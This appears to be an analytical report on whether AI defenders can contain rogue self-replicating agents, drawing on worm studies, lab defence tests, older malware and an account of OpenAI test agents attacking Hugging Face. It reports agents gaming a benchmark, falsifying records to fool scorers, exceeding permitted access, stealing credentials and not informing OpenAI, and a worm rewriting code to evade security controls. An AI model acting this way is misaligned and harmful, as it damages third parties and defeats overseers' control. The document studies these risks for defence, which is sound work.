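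Three of the machines had flaws that became public only in April and May 2026, after the model's training had ended. The worm read the published advisories and broke into these machines in 41 of 67 attempts. If it succeeded at most once per machine in each run, it took over about 90 per cent of these machines, compared with 70 per cent of the whole network. A weak model may be unable to discover such flaws, but it can exploit them once someone else publishes the details. Finding flaws first therefore helps defenders only if the owners install the fixes in time.

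Guan and colleagues dispute several earlier evaluations, including RepliBench, that found language models too weak to be a serious threat of this kind. They argue that small models lack knowledge more than reasoning, and that earlier testers used harnesses that were too simple. Their own harness divided each attack into stages and gave the model only the information relevant to the current stage. It also recorded what had failed and looked up known flaws in a database.

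Guan and colleagues may be right about hacking, but their evidence about copying is less clear. The model kept making errors when it tried to install itself on unfamiliar machines, so the researchers wrote special tools that did most of the installation. With these tools, the worm copied itself to 88 per cent of the machines it had taken over. This shows that a small model can spread with purpose-built tools, but not that it could spread without them. A rogue agent would have to write such tools or get them from someone else, and the researchers have withheld theirs.

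The agent had to find the machines, identify their flaws, write working attacks and solve installation problems that the tools couldn't handle. But it did not have to supply its own computing power. The researchers had only 30 suitable processors for 15 simultaneous runs, so all the copies did their reasoning on this shared pool, even after the worm had captured machines that were supposed to have their own processors.

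In a separate test, the researchers gave the agent administrator access to such machines, and it set up a working model and a copy of itself in 69 per cent of 32 attempts. The network had five such machines. If the worm took over 70 per cent of them and got its model working on 69 per cent of those, it would end up with two or three processors. At the speeds Guan and colleagues report, these could handle roughly 7 to 14 requests at once, compared with about 10 per run from the pool. So the worm might have been able to support itself by the end of the week, but the researchers didn't test spreading and self-support together in a single run.

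The shared pool may also explain why the worm spread slowly, since additional copies brought no additional computing power. The number of infected machines grew roughly linearly at first, not exponentially as in Palisade's simulator. The worm took about five days to reach half the network, infecting a little over three machines a day. A security team that cleaned and repaired four machines a day would have kept up, provided it could recognise which ones were infected.

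### What the experiments left out

None of these studies tested a population of agents under the conditions it would probably face outside a laboratory. The table shows how each study handled four of those conditions.

| Condition | Palisade | Worm study | Termination-threat tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active defenders | None | None | A simple process that removed copies |
| Hardened targets | One easy flaw on each target | At least one flaw on every machine | No break-in needed |
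| Scarce hardware | Suitable processors on every target | A shared pool outside the network | Machines already available on the cluster |
| Long-term survival | Three copies in under three hours | Seven days, with nobody removing copies | Until the new service was running |

Separate hacking tests by Liu and colleagues give some idea of how much easy targets matter. Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 59 per cent of tasks on single vulnerable machines within five attempts, but 37 per cent in networks, most of which mixed vulnerable and secure machines. The open-weight Kimi K2, a much earlier model than Kimi K3, fell from 24 to 5 per cent. Weaker models' success rates may therefore fall more sharply when they have to work out which machines are worth attacking, although the tasks were not identical. Liu and colleagues also write that no model got past an up-to-date firewall, but their results table shows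 three models solving one of the three firewall tasks.

A worm also wastes time on machines it can't break into. If only one machine in ten had been vulnerable and the worm had spent as long on each of the others, it would have taken about 50 days instead of five. Dividing the network into separate parts would slow it further. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) points out that this still stops the worm from spreading, as do repairing flaws, cancelling stolen passwords and isolating infected machines. Most organisations can do all of these without a frontier model.

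Air and colleagues think the main obstacle to self-replication in the real world would be finding servers that have suitable processors and flaws that current open-weight models can exploit. An agent that couldn't steal a processor could rent one able to run Qwen3.6-27B for $1 to $2 an hour. It would then have to earn up to about $1,460 a month per copy, and these experiments didn't require agents to earn any money.

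The worm's long-term survival is mostly untested. Guan and colleagues say that surviving copies could reinfect cleaned machines, but nobody cleaned any during the runs. They deliberately left out anything that would help the worm hide, so it left consistent traces that monitoring software could look for. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* therefore treats the study as stronger evidence that a worm can adapt than that it can operate in secret. However, the worm rewrote its own code a few times to get around local security controls, without being told to.

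Palisade's copies were less uniform. They transferred files in several ways and set up each new machine differently, even when they ran the same model with the same harness. This is some evidence that copies of one model vary without trying to, which would make it harder to use one captured agent to identify the rest of its family. But the variation was in installation details, and the copies may still have shared deeper habits, such as how they plan an attack.

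### AI defenders in the laboratory

Other researchers have added AI defenders to simulated networks, but their attackers did not copy themselves. *ZERO-APT* (2026) notes that earlier AI attackers had mostly faced targets that could neither detect nor respond to them. It describes a test in which the defender has to recognise an attack from system logs alone, with or without ordinary activity mixed in.

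Even simple AI defenders can be useful. In *PocketAgents*, Barbieri, Ferraz and Pereira Júnior (2026) had AI agents defend a small company network against an attack modelled on the DarkSide ransomware group. The agents contained it in 13 of 18 trials. In four of the other five, the software rejected the defending agent's report because it was in the wrong format, so connecting the model to the network controls more reliably might have helped more than using a more intelligent model.

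*Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues, 2026) provides the most relevant results. It tested Claude Opus 4.6 as an attacker on two simulated networks of 6 and 30 machines. When nothing defended the networks, the attacker reached every target. When Opus 4.6 also defended them with the best strategy tested, the attacker reached none. In a more realistic company network, the same defender reduced the number of captured machines by 45 per cent and slowed the attacker by a factor of three. An equally capable defender can have a large advantage, probably because it starts with control of the machines and can secure them before the attacker arrives. These results are more encouraging than those of *Cybersecurity AI* (2025), which found AI agents about as good at defence as at attack in hacking contests.

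Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues then replaced the defender with alias2-mini, a smaller model from Alias Robotics, the company where most of them work. It matched Opus 4.6 on several networks, including one that was already well protected. But in the company network it failed to change stolen passwords and locked itself out, and the attacker captured 11 of 13 machines, as many as with no defender. The weaker model did well enough when it mainly had to secure machines in advance, but much worse when it had to respond to an intruder. If that pattern holds, a more capable model would help defenders most after rogue agents have got in.

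These tests used a frontier attacker against an equal or weaker defender, whereas the optimistic argument about rogue agents is about a frontier defender against a weaker attacker. Reversing the roles would have shown little, because alias2-mini captured nothing in the smaller networks even without a defender.

Nobody appears to have published an experiment in which a stronger model defends a network against a weaker one that copies itself. The worm study would be a good starting point, because Guan and colleagues plan to release their test network and give vetted researchers access to the worm. Researchers could add ordinary users to the network and run the worm against a frontier model, the small model that the worm uses, and fixed rules that isolate any machine behaving suspiciously. All the defenders would need the same powers over the network, so that only their capability differed.

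Researchers would count how many machines were infected under each defender and how many uninfected machines the defender cut off. Guan and colleagues report an average of 20.4 infected machines, with a spread of 3.2. If that spread is a standard deviation, 15 runs per defender would usually be enough to detect a difference of three or four machines. If the frontier model did no better than the fixed rules, money would be better spent on improving the rules than on access to the newest model.

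## What real incidents show

In the best-documented contest so far between AI agents and defenders, the attackers had the stronger model, the reverse of what the optimistic argument assumes. Most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 ran an unreleased OpenAI model, while Hugging Face investigated them with the open-weight GLM-5.2. We therefore can't judge from this attack how well a frontier model hunts weaker agents. But it took place on live networks with real defenders, and OpenAI, Hugging Face and a team of outside investigators have described it in detail.

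### How the attack on Hugging Face unfolded

On 7 July, OpenAI restarted a series of tests with ExploitGym, a benchmark that tests whether an agent can exploit a known flaw in a program. Tens of thousands of agents ran in parallel, and OpenAI meant to isolate them from each other and from the internet. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reconstructs what the agents did instead. Wijk and Cotra work for METR and Greenblatt for Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, and they spent six days at OpenAI.

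ExploitGym's developers estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of its tasks cannot be solved in the intended way. Agents given these tasks looked for ways to cheat, and some found they could leave notes for each other on a server they all used to install software. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files this way. Around 95 per cent of these agents ran the unreleased model, which OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents. The rest ran GPT-5.6 Sol.

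Within hours, the agents worked out how to produce the correct answers. They didn't submit them, because they expected a second program to read their records and reject any answer obtained in the wrong way. OpenAI had not installed such a check, so the agents could have passed immediately. Instead, they looked for a way to fool the check they expected, which led them to Hugging Face. Hugging Face thinks the agents came to steal solutions, but Wijk and colleagues think they mainly wanted to learn how the scoring worked.

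Early on Saturday 11 July, one agent got a Hugging Face server to reveal private files and posted the news. Hundreds of agents dropped other work to join in, and about 700 eventually took part. OpenAI reports that the agents went from running commands on one server to having administrator access across several groups of machines in less than 13 hours. They ran code on 41 servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

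The attack had lost much of its strength before Hugging Face stopped it. At about 01:30 UTC on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped running at once, including all eleven that investigators had identified as the main coordinators. Wijk and colleagues think an outside process probably killed them, but don't know what it was. Hugging Face cut off the remaining agents on 13 July. Some noticed that their passwords no longer worked, and one guessed that the service was overloaded and waited for it to recover.

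Hugging Face recovered records of about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July, according to its timeline, as quoted in Schneier's *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026). The daily totals in *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, a summary by the IT company noze, work out at about 320 actions an hour on 11 July, 160 on 12 July and 80 on 13 July. The pace had fallen by three quarters by the day Hugging Face cut off access. It is unclear how Hugging Face would have fared against the full group.

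### Who noticed, and when

Hugging Face detected the attack itself. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), language models sort through the company's security alerts, and a combination of these alerts exposed the break-in. About 58 hours passed between the first theft of files and the agents' last recorded action, so detection took less than that, well under the ten-day median that Air and colleagues cite for companies in general.

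The response could have been faster. Several of Hugging Face's security tools raised signals during the attack, noze reports, but nobody connected them or took them seriously enough. The agents also attacked on a weekend. Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a responder within minutes on any day.

OpenAI had more warning and took longer. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) and OpenAI's own report describe several chances to stop the agents.

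| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI noticed | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| Around 26 May | An internal team saw an agent using a message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission | The agents went on using the message board |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool flagged agents scanning the internal network | On-call staff decided that the tests need not stop |
| 5 July | A server failure led responders to an unauthorised administrator account | Took the server offline, repaired the flaw and restarted the tests two days later |
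| 19 July | A monitoring tool flagged unusual activity on OpenAI's own systems | Stopped the tests, and found the link to Hugging Face the next day |

A better model would have done little to shorten the delay in June. The delay came from a wrong decision by the responders, who had already traced the scanning to the tests and found that the agents were using a message board.

Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July, and OpenAI contacted it the next day to ask whether OpenAI's own data was affected. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack against Hugging Face* (Willison, 2026) describes how OpenAI learned that it was responsible. On 20 July, OpenAI asked Hugging Face to cancel stolen passwords it had found in its own investigation. Hugging Face replied that it had already cancelled them because they had been used in the attack. By then, Hugging Face had reported the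 attack to the FBI, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI AI agent hacked Hugging Face, went undetected for days*.

OpenAI recognised its own agents nine days after the break-in began, a week after the victim had shut them out. That was 55 days after 26 May, the earliest date OpenAI has given for unauthorised internet access. Any comparison of detection times depends heavily on the starting point.

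### What the case says about the four premises

Hugging Face's defenders had a weaker model than the attacking agents, but it was good enough for the investigation. After hosted models refused the work, the defenders used GLM-5.2 to do in hours what would usually have taken days. The agents had disguised the data they sent, so a simple search of the logs recovered only a quarter of the stolen secrets. The defenders recovered the rest after working out the disguise with GLM-5.2's help.

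However, they were reading records of a past attack: their own logs and some of the agents' logs, which they had retrieved from an outside machine the agents had used as a base. A model that can explain a past attack may not be able to stop one in progress, when the evidence is incomplete and the attacker can react.

It is hard to judge how important computing power is, because the agents ran on OpenAI's machines. OpenAI could stop them by ending the tests, which nobody could do to an independent rogue population. Even so, the cleanup took more than a week. On 20 July, responders removed 22 administrator accounts the agents had created and disabled 311 storage areas they had used for messages. By 23 July, OpenAI had reports that every job using that family of models had been shut down, but it then found one more version, which was little used, and shut it down on 29 July.

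In the outside investigation, Wijk and colleagues used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models in six days, mostly to read some 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long. The AI agents reading them made serious mistakes. One missed a large amount of data, and another described nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. Defenders who delegate a hunt to AI may need nearly as much effort to check the results as to do the hunt themselves.

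The agents' shared habits made this work easier. They had begun their messages with the same two letters, and searching for those letters narrowed the roughly 20 million entries on the message board's server to 1.2 million, most of them fragments of files. A similar search found almost all the agents involved. This supports the idea that catching one copy can expose many others. But the investigators had complete records and knew what to look for, and a defender hunting an independent population would have neither advantage at first.

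OpenAI wiped the agents' first message board on 6 July, but new agents had built two more by the evening of 8 July. Most of the new agents ran a model that had trained while the first board existed, so it may have learned to look for a message board. On 19 July, agents running another OpenAI model found secret keys that earlier agents had left behind and used them to regain administrator access. Defenders who delete a rogue agent also have to find the passwords, keys and notes it leaves for later agents.

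The attack allows a small comparison between GPT-5.6 Sol and the stronger, unreleased model. One Sol agent reproduced a method that the unreleased model had discovered and ran its own code on a Hugging Face server. It then tried to get wider access and failed, while agents running the unreleased model took over whole groups of machines. A less capable agent can apparently use a stronger one's discovery without being able to build on it. But there were about nine times as many transcripts from the unreleased model, so it had many more chances to succeed.

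Working as a group probably helped the agents too. Some ran experiments that would ruin their own chance of passing the test but give the others useful information. A lone agent that did this would have failed. Wijk and colleagues think the group reached several goals that even a long-running single agent would have missed, but they say they can't tell how much of the coordination was useful and how much was a distraction.

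### Other breaches in 2026

In the weeks after the attack, Anthropic and Meta said that their models had also hacked real systems during tests. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) reports that Anthropic disclosed its cases on 30 July and that they went back to April. The earliest breach may therefore have gone undisclosed for three to four months. One of Anthropic's models, Mythos 5, published a malicious software package that ran on 15 systems.

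AISI recorded 19 unsanctioned actions by agents in its own hacking tests. In tests like these, the testers can notice such actions by reading back through the agent's record, though in some of the incidents that Transformer reviewed, noticing still took months. When agents attacked Hugging Face, the company had no access to their reasoning and did not know who had sent them, yet it responded within three days. It had a strong reason to investigate because the damage was on its own servers.

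Human attackers also used AI agents that July, in an operation against Taiwanese government systems. They relied on openly available agent frameworks, which a rogue agent could also obtain. But the operation is weaker evidence about independent agents, because people can choose the target, obtain servers and step in when an agent gets stuck. It is a case of ordinary hacking, in which better tools let the same people attack more targets.

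### Capable agents or careless security?

Ajeya Cotra, one of the outside investigators of the attack on Hugging Face, calls it a "losing battle" to rely only on making test environments more secure in Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder*. She argues that agents will be much more capable in six months and, if they are still inclined to cheat, will look for whatever holes remain.

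Others mainly blame poor basic security. The agents found working passwords that people had left exposed on the internet. At Hugging Face, a configuration mistake had given one shared account far more power than it needed, so when the agents stole its credentials, they gained control of several groups of machines at once. According to noze's summary, such mistakes did more damage than any newly discovered flaw. Alan Woodward, a professor of cybersecurity quoted by Scientific American, also rejects the word "rogue" because, he says, the agent did what it was asked to do and cheated along the way.

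Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who write the newsletter *AI as Normal Technology*, discuss both readings. They observe that the agents were bad at hiding their traces, which is a good reason not to exaggerate the threat. But the transcripts suggest a less comforting explanation, that the agents may have hardly tried to hide from people. At least a fifth of the agents whose transcripts Wijk and colleagues examined showed interest in falsifying their own records, and about 7 per cent succeeded in making small changes. For example, an agent could appear to run one command while running another. In every case the investigators saw, the agents were trying to deceive the automated scorer, not people.

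The agents also held back in some ways, though none of the 1,200 told OpenAI what was happening. According to Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026), one decided not to delete or restart Hugging Face's machines because of the ethical risks, although it kept using stolen access. An agent that wanted to survive or do damage might behave differently.

The events at OpenAI in early July favour the view that the agents succeeded because they were capable, rather than because the defenders were careless. OpenAI repaired the flaw the agents had exploited and withdrew a password they had shared, but within three days of the tests restarting, the agents had found another previously unknown flaw and were back on the internet. Fixing ordinary mistakes might only have delayed them. The case for carelessness is stronger at Hugging Face, where limiting that one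 account would have made the attack much less serious.

For weaker rogue agents, carelessness probably matters more, because using a published password takes far less skill than finding a new flaw. Every such mistake lowers the capability an agent needs to get in, so routine maintenance can make defenders a good deal safer even if their models are no better than the agents'.

### Agents that nobody has found

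The disclosed cases are a biased sample. Nearly all come from companies and institutes that were testing agents and recording the agents' actions. A rogue agent on a rented server leaves its developer no such records, and there may be no victim to report it.

Published detection times are biased in the same way, because a case has to be detected before anyone can publish it. Suppose ten groups of agents got loose on the same day. Defenders found five after an average of ten days, and the other five were still running on day 200. The published average would be ten days, but the ten groups would already have run for an average of 105 days.

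The known cases also can't be used to determine how many agents have gone undetected. Five known cases would imply about five undetected ones if defenders find half of all escaped agents, but 95 if they find one in twenty. The absence of a confirmed rogue population is therefore better evidence against a large, active one than against a few quiet agents.

### What happened to older malware

Older malware is a useful test of what happens when highly capable people hunt simple programs, because researchers could count many of the infections that nobody had removed. Infected computers regularly contacted certain internet addresses for instructions, so whoever controlled those addresses could see which computers were still contacting them.

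Conficker, a worm that attacked Windows computers, appeared in November 2008. It exploited a flaw that Microsoft had patched a month earlier, and by January 2009 estimates of the number of infected computers ranged from about 9 million to 15 million. Early versions generated a daily list of 250 internet addresses to check for new instructions. Microsoft, security companies and the organisations that manage internet addresses formed a working group to register or block those addresses before the worm's creators could use them. The creators responded with a version that generated 50,000 addresses a day, and the group arranged to block those too, with help from more than a hundred national registries.

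The defenders were vastly more intelligent than the worm. They took its code apart, predicted where it would check for commands and largely kept its creators from using it. But they couldn't repair millions of computers that belonged to other people. *Post-Mortem of a Zombie* (Asghari, Ciere and van Eeten, 2015) reports that nearly a million machines were still infected six years later, long after the worm's creators had abandoned it, and that national centres set up to help people clean their computers had made no visible difference.

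If Conficker shrank from 9 million machines to 1 million in six years, it lost about 30 per cent of its infections a year. The counts come from different methods, so this figure is approximate, but the decline was very slow for a program that defenders understood completely. They could find infected machines fairly easily, but had trouble getting the worm removed. A more intelligent defender would have had the same difficulty, because many owners never acted.

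The operation against GameOver Zeus succeeded more clearly. Criminals used this network of 500,000 to 1 million infected computers to steal from bank accounts. It was harder to attack than most such networks because the infected computers passed orders to one another instead of relying on a central server. Researchers studied how the computers communicated and found a way to redirect them. In June 2014, police and security companies in several countries used this method to take the network away from its operators.

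In July, the US Department of Justice told a court that nearly all the active infected computers now contacted only a government-controlled server. The operation had therefore achieved its purpose, even though infections had fallen by only 31 per cent and at least 345,000 computers were still infected. The criminals released a new version within weeks, but it remained much smaller than the original.

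Skill was decisive here because defenders could find one weakness, in how the computers communicated, that affected all of them. Defenders also had court orders that let them use it. The police who seized Emotet's servers in 2021 went further and used them to send infected computers a file that removed the program, but Emotet still returned later.

These successes depended on separating the infected computers from the people who gave them orders. Most of the computers then did nothing harmful, even if nobody cleaned them. A rogue agent decides for itself what to do next, so it might keep running after defenders cut its communications. The attack on Hugging Face slowed after its main coordinators stopped, but the remaining agents carried out thousands of actions before they lost access. To stop a population of agents that act independently, defenders would need a weak point that lets them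 disable the agents themselves, such as a hosted model they all use or a flaw in their shared harness. Without one, defenders would have to remove the copies machine by machine, which the owners of computers infected with Conficker mostly failed to do.

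## Relative lead, absolute thresholds and a closed gap

Defenders understood Conficker completely but couldn't get it removed, which is relevant to a disagreement about what safety from rogue AI agents depends on. Some people think it depends on how far the agents' models trail the frontier, because defenders can use each new frontier model against agents that run older ones. The policy researcher Helen Toner, in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, describes a version of this view in which GPT-6-level defences stop GPT-5-level hacking. Others think safety depends mainly on the agents' absolute capabilities. If an agent can rent a server, earn enough to pay for it and start a copy of itself, it may survive even if its pursuers' models are six years ahead.

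Each side is right about some tasks, and a little algebra helps to show which.

### Lag and delay

The following model is our own and leaves out a great deal. Suppose that frontier capability rises by *g* points a month. Rogue agents trail by a lag of *L* months, so at time *t* their capability is *g*(*t* − *L*). Real defences trail the frontier too, because someone has to find the flaws with the new model, write the repairs and get them installed. If this deployment delay is *d* months, the strength of the defences is *g*(*t* − *d*), and their advantage over the agents is

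*g*(*t* − *d*) − *g*(*t* − *L*) = *g*(*L* − *d*).

The defenders' better models therefore keep the agents out only if *L* is larger than *d*. Faster progress, meaning a larger *g*, increases whichever advantage already exists, so it helps a defender who installs repairs quickly and harms one who doesn't.

The table uses the lag of 6 to 7 months that Epoch AI estimated for hacking in October 2026. The cases are illustrations.

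| Deployment delay | Possible case | Defences compared with agents |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | A browser that updates itself | 5 to 6 months ahead |
| 3 months | A company that installs updates every quarter | 3 to 4 months ahead |
| 6.5 months | A company that tests every update at length | About level |
| 12 months | A factory that stops for maintenance once a year | 5 to 6 months behind |
| 24 months | A hospital that has to replace old equipment first | 17 to 18 months behind |
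| No repair ever | An abandoned router | Further behind every month |

Xiao, Abbott and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits*, found a median delay of 19 days between Mozilla publishing a repair in Firefox's source code and releasing the version that contained it. Windows Autopatch, a Microsoft service that automates updates, typically takes seven days to offer a repair to 90 per cent of a company's enrolled devices, and forces a restart on day eleven. Updating other business software often takes many weeks or months. These figures exclude the time needed to find the flaw and write the repair.

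A well-organised defender can still be fast. In April 2026, Firefox 150 fixed 271 flaws that Mozilla had found with an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, according to a Mozilla statement quoted in *Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox* (Schneier, 2026). GLM-5.3, the first open-weight model with similar results at writing exploits, came out about four months later, so *L* was clearly larger than *d* for those flaws.

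Most organisations are slower than Mozilla. Experts interviewed for Axios' *AI is breaking cybersecurity's patch playbook* (2026) expect that over the next two to three years, attackers will automate before defenders benefit from AI. Average delays are also misleading, because agents can choose where to go. If 990 hosting companies have a delay of one month and ten have a delay of two years, the average is about five weeks, but rogue agents could settle at the ten slowest companies.

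For a task that no defence affects, however, the agents need a fixed level of capability, and the lead determines only when they reach it. If the frontier reached that level on 1 January, agents 6.5 months behind would reach it in mid-July. With twice the lag, they would reach it the following February. Once they had reached it, the lead would no longer matter for that task.

The model's weakest assumption is that capability grows steadily. After a jump like the one in April 2026, the forward-looking lag is the one that matters, and nobody knows it at the time. But a defender can shorten *d*, and in this model, installing repairs a month sooner helps as much as holding the agents back by another month.

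### When a repair helps attackers first

Publishing a repair helps defenders, but it also shows attackers where the flaw was. Mozilla adds repairs to Firefox's public source code, where it describes them as ordinary improvements, before it ships them to users. Security specialists call this delay the patch gap.

In October 2026, Epoch AI tested whether an open-weight model could exploit this gap. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) describes a set-up meant to imitate an unsophisticated attacker. According to KIberblick's *Offenes Modell macht Patches zu Exploits* (2026), the model, GLM-5.3, received a version of Firefox, a few simple tools and everything that was public on that version's release day. The researchers told it to look for fixes that had not yet reached the stable release, then gave it no further help. It had to recognise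 which changes concerned security, choose a flaw and build a web page that would steal a file from the computer of anyone who opened it.

GLM-5.3 succeeded against all six versions of Firefox that were current between 17 September and 26 October. Each attack cost about $1,000 in computing. The model had up to 48 hours per version, and its fastest attempt took 12 hours. A real attacker could use a web page carrying such an attack to steal saved passwords or the cookies that keep people signed in to websites. Some of the stolen accounts would give a rogue agent servers or money.

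For the most recent versions of Firefox, GLM-5.3 had to combine a flaw revealed by a repair with an unpublished one, because the browser's other protections still blocked access to the file. Mozilla repaired the unpublished flaw in Firefox 159.0 on 27 October, so later versions should be harder to attack. The researchers spent more than $100,000 on the Firefox work, including preliminary tests and a realistic offline environment. They spent about as much on similar attacks against Chrome, all of which failed, though they think better prompts or a stronger open-weight model might succeed.

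A capability lead matters a great deal for whether a model can build an exploit at all. When Xiao and colleagues gave closed models 18 Firefox repairs, Mythos Preview built eight working exploits, Opus 4.8 built two and Opus 4.6 built one. (The models attacked only the browser's JavaScript engine, which is easier than attacking the whole browser.) But once a model can build an exploit, being better at it gains little time. If a repair is public for 19 days before release and GLM-5.3 needs two days to build an exploit, the attacker has 17 days left, only two fewer than with a model that worked instantly.

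Faster releases help more. If every fix went out in the next weekly update, an attacker who needed two days would have at most five days left, plus however long users took to restart their browsers. Firefox and Chrome both now ship updates weekly.

Real attackers already work at this speed. In 2017, the WannaCry attack came 59 days after Microsoft released a fix for the flaw it used. In 2026, Digital Today reported that attackers hit the program Langflow 20 hours after a flaw in it was disclosed, and the program Marimo after 9 hours 41 minutes. Axios quotes a researcher at the security firm Dream who saw an attacker produce a working exploit in nine hours, before many companies would have met to approve a fix, and use it against government customers.

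Ament and colleagues recommend keeping repairs private until they are ready to ship. Mozilla already withholds some of the tests that show how to trigger a flaw, and according to its *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026), it ordinarily keeps detailed bug reports private for several months after a repair. Mozilla also plans to stagger some repairs, so that an attacker who learns about a flaw in one layer of protection gets fewer clues about the next, Thomas reports in *Firefox : pourquoi Mozilla veut éviter de publier certains correctifs en même temps*. Staggering repairs may, however, leave a known flaw open for longer. Mozilla could also give each sensitive repair to GLM-5.3 before publishing it to see whether the model can build an attack. At $1,000 a test, that would be cheap for a browser with 200 million users.

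Keeping source code secret protects software less when models can read compiled programs. Microsoft doesn't publish the Windows source code, but Mythos Preview turned eight of 21 Windows patches into exploits that gave an ordinary user full control of the machine, at about $2,000 each. No other model in that test produced such an exploit, and it is unclear how soon an open-weight model will be able to.

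### What defenders can make harder

A rogue population needs to do several things, and defences affect some of them much more than others.

| Task | What defenders can do about it | What mainly decides the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Break into maintained computers | Repair flaws, change passwords, separate networks | Lag compared with delay |
| Open accounts and rent servers | Check identities and payments | Lag compared with delay at the least careful company |
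| Hide among ordinary customers | Compare records and investigate | Lag compared with delay, and access to records |
| Break into abandoned devices | Persuade owners or internet providers to disconnect them | Absolute threshold, unless someone disconnects them |
| Run a downloaded model on machines they control | Nothing until someone finds the machines | Absolute threshold |
| Install a copy on such a machine | Nothing until someone finds the machine | Absolute threshold |
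| Earn money from ordinary online work | Freeze payments they can identify | Mostly an absolute threshold |

An agent that passes every absolute threshold still needs a machine and has to avoid removal. Defenders can therefore stop a population of agents by blocking just one task it can't do without. But agents can switch to another method for the same task. If defenders protect every maintained computer, agents can rent servers, and if every hosting company checks identities properly, agents can try abandoned devices. Defenders have to close every route to a machine, because agents only need to be capable enough to use the least defended one.

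Money is probably the hardest thing to deny rogue agents. A customer who pays one $20 to translate a document gets what they wanted and has no reason to complain. Competition from legitimate agents doing the same work limits what rogue agents can earn, and could push the price below the cost of running a rogue copy.

The capability a model needs to cause serious harm can also be an absolute threshold, which doesn't depend on how capable the defenders' models are. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* gives the example of models that predict how proteins behave, where even a very capable model may not easily find a cure for a toxic agent that someone designed with a somewhat weaker one. Defenders could then stay ahead indefinitely and still be unable to prevent the damage.

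### Adaptation buffers

In her 2025 essay, Toner distinguishes policies aimed at the frontier from those aimed at a fixed level of capability. A government that wants to know who is building the most advanced systems can watch the largest data centres. Stopping everyone from reaching a particular capability is much harder, because the cost of reproducing it falls quickly after someone first achieves it. Toner compares this to a world where building an atomic bomb took less uranium every year, until inspectors had to watch anyone with a large enough plot of land.

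Toner proposes treating the lag as an adaptation buffer, a limited period in which defenders know what others will soon be able to do and can prepare for it. AISI similarly describes the gap between closed and open-weight models as preparation time. Defenders can build frontier models into security products during this period, but Toner also recommends measures that need no AI, such as training power grid operators and planning how to recover from a large attack. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) also presents adaptation as a complement to restricting what models can do.

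Toner suggests two ways of lengthening the buffer. One is to delay the spread of a capability somewhat. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai delayed publishing GLM-5.3's weights by two weeks, during which selected security partners had access. That added about 7 per cent to a lag of six and a half months. The other way is to forecast capabilities before they reach the frontier. If defenders forecast a capability *w* months before it gets there, they have *L* + *w* months to prepare. With a lag *L* of 6.5 months and six months' warning, they could finish a project that takes a year.

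However, defenders have to believe the forecast early enough to fund their defenses. Toner also warns that the buffer could be too short if AI advances very fast or if several threats arrive together. A new technique could make already public models much better at hacking. The buffer for that capability would then be zero, since nobody could recall the models.

Her argument is about people who misuse AI. She explicitly leaves out AI takeover, and is less hopeful that adaptation would work against machines more capable than humans. Her argument should still apply to rogue agents running open-weight models, because defenders can download the same model and find out what it can do. It doesn't apply to an agent running a frontier model that has just escaped from its developer, because defenders have had no time to adapt.

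### When both sides invest more

If agents and defenders both get better models and more computing power, which side gains may depend on how much they are investing overall. In 2019, Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe studied how the offence–defence balance, the relative cost of attacking and defending successfully, changes as both sides invest more. According to *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025), they found that in computer security, extra investment tends to help attackers when overall investment is low and defenders when it is high.

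A simple example shows why this might happen. Suppose a program has 20 flaws, and attackers and defenders each have the same chance *p* of finding any given flaw, independently of each other. Defenders repair what they find. The expected number of flaws that only the attackers know about is 20*p*(1 − *p*).

| Chance of finding each flaw | Flaws that only attackers know about |
|---|---|
| 5 per cent | 0.95 |
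| 50 per cent | 5 |
| 95 per cent | 0.95 |
| 99 per cent | 0.2 |

When both sides search a program a little, attackers find flaws that defenders miss, but when both search it thoroughly, attackers have almost nothing left to find. Better models for everyone could therefore make the program less safe at first and much safer later. It is hard to tell which stage real software has reached. Mozilla repaired 271 flaws in one release of Firefox, but six months later GLM-5.3 could still exploit a flaw there that nobody had published. Every new feature may also add flaws.

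A capability lead helps in this example too. If defenders find 95 per cent of the flaws and attackers find only 50 per cent, attackers have an average of 0.5 usable flaws, compared with 0.95 if they also found 95 per cent. But installing the repairs matters far more. On a computer without them, attackers can use all ten flaws they find.

*Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* raises the related objection that more investment favours defenders only if they invest. Leading technology companies will, but a small clinic with old equipment and no security staff may not, and an attacker who invests will gain against a defender who doesn't. Average security across all organisations could improve without improving in the places where rogue agents are most likely to hide.

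*The Adversarial Discount* (2026) describes another way investment in AI could disappoint defenders. In its mathematical model, attackers use AI both to strengthen their attacks and to erode the protection that the defender's AI provides. The more the defender invests in AI, the more attackers gain from eroding that protection. For example, if a company lets a model sort all its security alerts, attackers have a new reason to learn how to fool that model. This can shrink the defender's initial advantage, although the defender may still be better off than if it had invested nothing.

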